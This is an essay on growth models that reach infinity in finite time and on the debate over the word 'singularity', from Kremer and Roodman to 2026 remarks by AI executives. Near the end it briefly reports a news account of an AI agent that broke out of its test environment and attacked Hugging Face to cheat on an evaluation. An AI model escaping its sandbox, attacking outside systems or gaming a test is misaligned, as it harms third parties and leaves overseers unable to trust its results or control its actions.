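Let L be the population and A the stock of knowledge. The second assumption is A' = BLA, where B is a constant. Output depends on knowledge and labour, with diminishing returns because land is limited, and output per person is fixed. Together these give

L' = ((1 − α)/α) B L²,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly returns diminish. This has the same form as x' = x², so the simplest model in which people produce ideas and ideas feed people reaches infinity at a finite date.

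Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population over a very long period. He also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of a curve. While Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania were cut off from one another, technology advanced faster in the more populous regions, as the theory implies.

A feedback loop can diverge even if no part of it would alone. Suppose the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to the power 0.5 and on capital raised to the power 0.6. With capital held constant, knowledge never reaches infinity. But suppose better technology also raises output, and people reinvest some of that output in capital. Johansen and Sornette show that, for a constant population, this system diverges if the two exponents add up to more than 1, as they do here. Growth can therefore accelerate even as new ideas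 become harder to find.

A quantity can also stay finite at a singularity. For example, the solution of p = exp(tp) that starts at 1 has grown only to 2.718 by t = 0.368, when its rate of change becomes infinite. The shock waves that von Neumann studied have the same feature. Mathematically, then, the rate of progress can become infinite while the amount of progress remains finite.

### Infinity as a change of regime

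Johansen and Sornette fitted formulas that reach infinity at a specific date to two thousand years of population and world output and to up to two centuries of stock-market prices. Their main estimate for that date was 2052, give or take ten years. They wrote that an infinite population is "clearly impossible on a finite Earth", and took the date to mark an abrupt change to a new regime. They could only guess at what would follow, suggesting a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the colonisation of other planets.

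Johansen and Sornette compared human growth to the motion of Euler's disk, a heavy coin that spins on a smooth surface. As the coin settles, it wobbles faster and faster, and in the ideal equations it completes infinitely many turns before it stops. Friction and air drag prevent this near the end of a real coin's spin, but the coin still stops abruptly. Johansen and Sornette argued that friction and the Earth's limited size would similarly keep human growth from reaching infinity. They thought this had already begun, because population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the date they predicted for the singularity.

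Eighty years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, but it is most of a lifetime. Their interpretation is also hard to refute, since both acceleration and slowdown would support it. The date depends on how one fits the curve. A simple diverging formula gave 2078 for population and about 2067 for the two main American stock indices. They reached 2052 by adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. For the Dow Jones index, they also rejected most of the fits because the parameters looked unreasonable.

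Their Dow Jones formula forecast that the index would be at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, although they warned against trusting the formula close to the singularity. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. From that level, it would have had to grow by about 40% a year to reach 100,000 by the end of 2026.

### Roodman's history of world output

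In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman studied the value of everything people produced from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He thought output was a better guide than population to humanity's capacity for innovation. The early output figures are rough, but they depend largely on population estimates, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800.

His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates that the percentage growth rate of output rises in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. On a suitable graph, the data lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. If one extends the line, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and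 infinity in 2047.

Roodman hoped that a model with random shocks would make infinite output possible instead of inevitable. He represented plagues, wars and lucky inventions as random variation, and ran the model thousands of times from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty runs, output became infinite before 3000 BCE, and in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. But when he started the model from the actual output of 2019, the chance that output would never become infinite was about one in 10⁶⁹. The median date for it to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

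Such numbers apply only to the model, and Roodman's own checks show where it differs from the historical record. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model would have forecast from earlier data, so nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

Output per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year, which is the main evidence against extending his line. Standard growth models, which the economist Robert Solow pioneered, produce steady growth, but only because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman found that if the economy can invest in technology as it invests in factories, steady growth essentially disappears and output tends either to explode or to decay.

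His colleague Tom Davidson offers an explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If ideas get harder to find, an economy needs an exponentially growing population just to keep growing exponentially. Growth accelerates only if extra output also leads to extra people. Davidson argues that the same models can explain both why growth accelerated for so long and why it has not accelerated since 1880. On this view, growth would not start accelerating again by itself, but it might if machines could do the work of researchers.

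### Lags and limits

Roodman agrees that output will not become infinite, partly because inventions take time to spread. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Output is the size of the first three multiplied by technology. In each generation, the economy increases every input by an amount equal to current output. The table continues his example for two more generations.

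| Generation | Amount of each input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 3,261,636 |

The inputs follow the same rule as x' = x², except that they grow in steps. The smooth version reaches infinity in the time that one generation takes in the stepped version. After ten generations, output in the stepped version is an enormous but finite number with 417 digits. As long as each round of invention and investment takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Output again reaches infinity in a finite time if the rounds keep getting shorter, as they did in Yudkowsky's series of doublings.

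Time lags prevent output from becoming infinite, but it can still grow very large. Natural resources could have a harsher effect. When Roodman added a stock of resources that the economy uses up faster than sunlight replenishes it, output exploded and then collapsed. The boom used up the resources it depended on, so output did not level off at a ceiling as it would under the resistance Benford describes. Roodman does not offer this as a forecast, because his equations do not allow for people changing their behaviour when resources run short. He treats both the explosion and the collapse as signs that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

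Most forecasts require only a high growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. He reports that Roodman's model gives an even chance of reaching that rate by 2043, four years before its median date for infinity. The forecast of explosive growth could therefore come true even if the equations failed completely in those last four years.

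### Two kinds of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones called these two cases "Type I" and "Type II" explosions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They classified Kurzweil's forecast as Type I, which fits his equations. Vinge's 1993 paper seemed to them to predict a Type II explosion, although Vinge had denied this in 1998.

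The type of explosion depends on which work machines take over. A Type I explosion follows if they do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at its old pace of 2% a year. Output is then proportional to capital, and better technology makes each unit of capital more productive. If the economy grows by 5% a year at first, and we ignore wear and tear, growth rises to about 8% a year after 35 years, 14% after 70 and 26% after 105.

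If machines also do all the research, technology feeds back on itself, and the central equation resembles A' = A^(1+φ), where A is the level of technology. If φ is above zero, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec's 2003 rule has the same form. If φ is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth slows.

A Type II explosion does not require full automation in these models. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still reaches infinity if production depends strongly enough on technology. Charles Jones later said the last step of the published proof was wrong and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands.

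That example assumes, however, that producers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that they largely cannot. In an economy where half the tasks are mental and half are physical, for example, output might be the harmonic mean of productivity in the two halves. If both start at 1 and mental productivity becomes infinite, output only doubles. Moving all the workers and machines into physical tasks doubles it again, to four times its original level.

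Real economies show something similar. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face limits from the laws of thermodynamics. Yet economic growth has not accelerated. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such obstacles "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer gives us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but has not made us 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though weak links would slow the acceleration.

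The philosopher Max More had reached a similar view without equations in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations. Because these needs would limit the speed of change, he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with no sudden break.

Growth could also slow because new ideas become harder to find, even with no human workers left in the process. Aghion and colleagues write that AI may solve a problem with the fishermen (the researchers) without changing "what is in the pond" (the ideas left to find). If the best ideas have already been found, even faster researchers will find less and less.

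### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in American data. He set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, another finite definition. His central question was how easily information technology can replace labour and other conventional inputs. If it replaces them easily, growth can speed up enormously. If it does not, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy, because people still need things like food that computing cannot replace.

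In one simulation, capital improves by 10% a year and replaces labour fairly easily. Growth stays unremarkable for decades and then, in his phrase, "goes off the charts after about 70 years". This is a Type I explosion, meaning the growth rate is finite at every date.

Nordhaus derived seven signs that such an explosion would produce, and found two of them.

| Expected sign | US data | Found? |
|---|---|---|
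| Spending shifts towards fast-improving industries | No such shift | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, drifting down | No |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Slower than output | No |
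| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Intellectual property up from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Even the two positive signs implied a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent rate, it will reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The other sign implied a wait of more than a century. In the version published in a journal, Nordhaus (2021) still tentatively concludes that the Singularity is "not near".

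The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way when the data ended, but weaker evidence about how far off one was. Nordhaus dated the two positive signs by extending trends at a steady pace, although the hypothesis he was testing is that such trends accelerate. In Moravec's equation for people and computers working together, growth looks like ordinary exponential growth until shortly before it reaches infinity. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also pointed out that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data. Roodman's data cover twelve thousand years, but his model includes much less detail about how growth works.

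Nordhaus thought that physical laws need not, in theory, rule out accelerating growth, because production can use fewer and fewer resources. His example is the energy that computers need for each calculation, which has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC of the 1940s. That leaves room for a great deal of growth, but infinite output would still need infinite energy as long as each unit needs some minimum amount, however small.

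### Software that improves itself

Researchers have asked the same question about AI software alone, where factories and mines matter less. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with Forethought. They imagined AI systems doing all the research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

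Better software lets the same chips do more research. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the last, and growth is only exponential, as it would be in Yudkowsky's series. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, and the equation reaches infinity. When r is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 was plausible.

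They did not expect growth to reach infinity. Software on a given set of chips can become only so efficient, and r should fall as software approaches that limit. In a second Forethought report that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden included such limits. They estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

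The forecast that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, also from 2025, contains a similar acceleration. It uses an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the longest tasks the system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes a time d, the total for all the doublings is

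S = d + 0.9d + 0.81d + …

If the first doubling takes time d and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time is S = d + 0.9d + 0.81d + .... The terms after the first add up to 0.9S, so S = d + 0.9S, which gives S = 10d. If the first doubling takes six months, the time horizon becomes infinite after five years. The first ten doublings increase it about a thousandfold and take about 65% of that time, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take the rest.

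One of the blogger titotal's objections to this curve, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), was that it reaches infinity on a date that does not depend on how capable AI systems are at the start. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. AI systems that start with a horizon of 15 minutes will be able to do a month of work, or about 160 hours, in 3.1 years, and systems that start at one second will take 4.3 years. A starting horizon 900 times shorter therefore adds only 14 months, whereas with a constant doubling time of six months it would add almost five years. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and there was little evidence for that particular figure.

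An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. If an AI system could complete tasks of every length with the required reliability, its horizon would be infinite by definition, but nothing physical would have become infinite. Similarly, a car's travel time to the next town becomes infinite when its speed falls to zero. A curve that reaches infinity could therefore be the right kind of curve for this measure, but we still wouldn't know whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, or when the curve would reach infinity.

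Researchers have since measured an acceleration in AI. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, November 2026). The evaluation organisation METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

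A sevenfold increase in speed is large, but both rates are finite. For growth to diverge, the rate would have to keep rising fast enough to exceed every limit before a definite date, and a single increase cannot show that. Loss also cannot fall below zero, so the faster it falls, the sooner it must slow down.

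## Is "singularity" a misleading name?

The name misleads in two ways. It suggests that something will become infinite, which hardly any futurist predicts, and that everything will change at a single moment, which many futurists deny. The best defence of the name is that physicists treat singularities in their theories as signs that a theory has stopped working. Several writers on machine intelligence have dropped the word, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still using it in 2026.

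### The case against the word

On Backreaction, Hossenfelder objects to a sentence comparing the technological singularity to a black hole's event horizon, a comparison based on the idea that nobody can see past either. She replies that there is no singularity at the horizon and that prediction does not fail there. The horizon blocks the view only for people who stay outside it, and nobody can stay outside the future, so it is a poor metaphor for a date in history.

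She also writes that there are "like 17 different definitions" of the technological singularity, and that none has anything to do with a singularity in mathematics or physics. The second claim goes a little too far, because Moravec's formulas for machine intelligence have poles, which are singularities in the strict sense. Physicists also use the word for some sudden but finite changes. One of Hossenfelder's readers gives the example of water, whose density drops by about 8% when it freezes.

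Another reader points out that the singularity of a simple black hole is more like a future disaster than a place. Hossenfelder answers that it lies at radius zero, which is as good a definition of the centre as any. But the reader is right about what a traveller would experience. Someone who falls into a black hole with the mass of the Sun reaches the singularity within about 15 millionths of a second, whatever they do. In this respect, "singularity" suits a future event better than the word's critics allow.

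Jones, who pointed out that an exponential has no singularity, also doubts that a single number can measure technological progress. He writes on Soft Machines that technology sped up during the Industrial Revolution, but he doesn't count this as a singularity because the pace then settled at a higher level. He also objects that the idea of a technological break in human history "owes a great deal" to religious forebears. Physicists' singularities in time, the Big Bang and a possible final collapse of the universe, are close to the old religious themes of creation and the end of the world.

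The forecast's origins are not evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a forecast can be correct wherever it came from. But they help explain why many people hear the word as prophecy. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about readers who learn of the Singularity from a blog post about a newspaper article and conclude that it is "geek religion".

Tim Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense* is the most sustained attack on the name. Tyler thinks the word implies either that something becomes infinite or that something happens only once. He calls the infinite version ridiculous and says that "practically no futurists actually support it". He also notes that futurists disagree about whether their metaphor is a singularity or an event horizon. Kurzweil, for example, has used both.

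Tyler also denies that forecasts will fail at any particular point. He attributes their failure to chaos, in which small uncertainties grow into large ones, and notes that some things are unpredictable after a few seconds while others are predictable for billions of years. This is true of chaos, but Vinge's argument was about minds that people cannot outguess, and such minds could arrive at a fairly definite time.

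His argument that machines will overtake people gradually is stronger. People differ widely in intelligence, and machines already exceed them at some tasks while lagging far behind at others. How gradual the overtaking would be depends on how wide the human range is compared with how fast machines improve. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Suppose it starts at zero and gains one point a year, and everyone alive scores between 100 and 103. The machines are less intelligent than everyone for a century, then pass everyone within three years without any acceleration. If people scored between 50 and 150, overtaking them would take a hundred years, and nobody would call it a singularity.

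### The defence

One of Hossenfelder's readers on Backreaction defends the metaphor. The reader argues that if each generation of AI systems builds the next one faster, the time between generations may shrink to zero, and the equation for technological progress then reaches infinity. Since infinite technology makes no sense, the equation must have stopped describing the world, as general relativity does at the centre of a black hole. Hossenfelder replies that such an equation has left the range in which it applies. She says she is being uncharitable to the word, not the idea, so she and the reader disagree mainly about the name.

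Sandberg defends growth models that reach infinity on the same grounds. He thinks we should judge a model mainly by how well it fits the past and present, and not by how it might misbehave in the future. Some economists have applied a stricter test. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen considered the rule

X' = gX^φ,

where X is knowledge and g and φ are constants. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is below 1, knowledge was zero at some date in the past. They considered both results implausible, which left only φ = 1, or exponential growth. Sandberg objects that nobody needs a simple model to hold for all time. A rule with φ = 1.1 might describe several centuries well and fail only near its singularity.

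Sandberg thinks the name has encouraged a similar mistake. People have assumed that the technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and that they can therefore ignore it "as unphysical".

The defence works best for writers whose equations do reach infinity, such as Solomonoff, who took his infinity as a sign that the equations had failed. It works less well for Vinge and Kurzweil, who made the word famous. In physics, the theory itself produces the infinity, which physicists take as a sign that something is wrong. Kurzweil's formulas give no such sign because they are finite at every date. Vinge expected forecasts to fail because of new minds, not because of anything in a formula.

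### How the meanings multiplied

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Yudkowsky sorted the meanings of "singularity" into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of accelerating change is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date new technologies fairly precisely. The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that people or machines with improved minds can improve minds further. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a nuclear chain reaction.

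If each improvement leads on average to 1.01 others, a thousand rounds multiply the number of improvements per round by about 21,000. If it leads to 0.99 others, the process dies out after about a hundred improvements in total. Even the first case reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds also get shorter fast enough, and Yudkowsky writes that the process eventually "hits physical limits".

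Yudkowsky argues that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, if superhuman minds make progress run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, we cannot use smooth curves to date future inventions. He was annoyed by writers who mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste".

Two years later, Sandberg listed nine meanings. The table gives them in plain words and adds whether each involves an infinity.

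| Meaning | What happens | Does anything become infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Only under some growth laws |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | Only under some growth laws |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Only under some growth laws |
| Superintelligence | Minds smarter than people appear | No |
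| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future | No |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | In some equations, but not in the world |
| Inflection point | Progress reaches its top speed and begins to slow | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Yes |

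Only infinite progress requires an infinity by definition. Sandberg mentions one possible believer, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory predicts that a collapsing universe will reach infinite information at its final singularity. The collapse takes a finite time by the clock, but its inhabitants experience it as infinite, much as Yudkowsky's series of doublings takes only four calendar years. Tipler's singularity is one in the physicist's sense, but it comes at the end of the universe, not in this century.

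A model of cities shows how the equations of a complexity disaster can contain an infinity that no one expects to happen. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person. Their growth formula therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, but they expected resources to run short first and growth to reverse. A city can postpone the collapse with a major innovation, which starts a new cycle of growth, but larger cities have less time before they need the next one. If output rises with population to the power 1.2, a city that starts a cycle ten times larger has 37% less time. Innovations would have to come faster and faster, until the series of cycles itself approached a singularity.

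Later definitions have not settled whether the Singularity is a moment. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe it as "an event or phase" that will radically change civilization. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* calls the confusion regrettable and offers its own definition. It describes an unprecedented "radical discontinuity" in history that AI systems comprehensively more intelligent than people will trigger. Such a discontinuity would be abrupt, but it need not involve infinite growth.

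### Writers who changed the name

Tyler would go back to "intelligence explosion", which is older than Vinge's use of "singularity". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the term in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

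Tyler considers the objection that explosions start suddenly and then fade, whereas intelligence is growing gradually. He answers that an explosion also begins with exponential growth and fades only later. His comparison is good, and the name "explosion" also has the advantage that nobody expects an explosion to be infinite. But it suggests speed and destruction, which a slow or peaceful transition would not involve.

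Damien Broderick named his 1997 book *The Spike* after the shape of a graph of progress that shoots upwards. A spike has a finite height, so the name doesn't imply infinite growth. But it still suggests a near-vertical curve, so Kelly's objection about the scale of the graph applies to it too. Vinge liked another alternative, "the transcendence".

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" in a moderate sense, to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He distinguishes this from a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

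Chalmers illustrates the strict sense by adding intelligence to Yudkowsky's doubling argument. Suppose that every two subjective years, machines design successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each generation takes half as much calendar time as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers writes that this process "would truly deserve the name", but that the laws of physics rule it out. He still thinks machines might reach the physical limits of speed and intelligence, which are probably far beyond human abilities, so the name is "not altogether inappropriate".

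His main argument needs only a finite threshold, superintelligence, which he defines as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something prevents it, people will build human-level AI within centuries, and superintelligence will follow within decades.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Singularity Institute, preferred Good's term in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They explained that they did not want to defend several claims that people associate with "singularity". Their argument did not assume, for example, that Moore's law would continue or that progress would accelerate. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following year.

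Yudkowsky later wrote that the word had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's law. "So forget the word", he added. This was a considerable change from his 1996 essay, which had derived an infinity from Moore's law. Chalmers notes that by 2010 the essay carried the label "obsolete".

Bostrom distinguished the meanings of "singularity" in his 1998 comment on Vinge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) writes that people have used the word in too many senses and that it has gathered an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopianism. Most of these meanings and associations are irrelevant to his argument, so he uses the terms "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead.

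Bostrom also wanted to separate his argument from graphs of economic growth. He cites Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks, or grow roughly 67-million-fold in a year. Even this would be ordinary exponential growth at a new rate. The shifts to farming and industry would count as earlier breaks of this kind, so such a break need not happen only once. But Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern and thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

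### The word in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has helped keep the word in use. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The metaphor suits his point, because people could cross an event horizon without noticing, and Altman finds life with AI "much less weird than it seems like it should be". But he does not treat the horizon as a barrier to prediction, since he forecasts that AI systems will probably find novel insights in 2026 and that robots may do physical tasks in 2027.

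Altman writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", on an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Kelly made nearly the same observation about exponentials in 2006 and concluded that the Singularity never arrives, whereas Altman concludes that it is already happening. The shape of the curve alone doesn't support either conclusion. The fastest pace Altman imagines is a decade of research in a month, or 120 times the normal rate.

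Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended a product launch in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He explained afterwards that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). In an interview published in June, he repeated the image and suggested that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Taken literally, this means change at a hundred times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, which is still a finite rate.

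In July Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the remarks with an incident a few days earlier, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, did not think this showed that the singularity had arrived. He said AI systems would also have to set their own goals and sustain themselves, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

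Journalists mostly explained the word in terms of self-improvement. ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". If helping to design computers is enough to meet these definitions, the moment passed decades ago, because computers were already doing this when Yudkowsky and his critics argued about it in 1996. If machines must improve themselves without people, it has not come yet. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

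Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. That name is better if progress is exponential, and it does not suggest that anything special happens on a particular date.

*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Altman was saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". He had placed the singularity behind the event horizon in 2025 and in the present in July 2026. He may have changed his mind, but more probably he uses the word loosely for a period of rapid self-improvement whose start nobody can date.

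Altman's December remarks are closer to Vinge's meaning than his earlier ones. He said it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly, and that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. Vinge had treated this loss of foresight as a consequence of superhuman minds. Altman suggested that governments could prevent it by limiting how far AI systems may surpass people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He did not think the limit would have to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.
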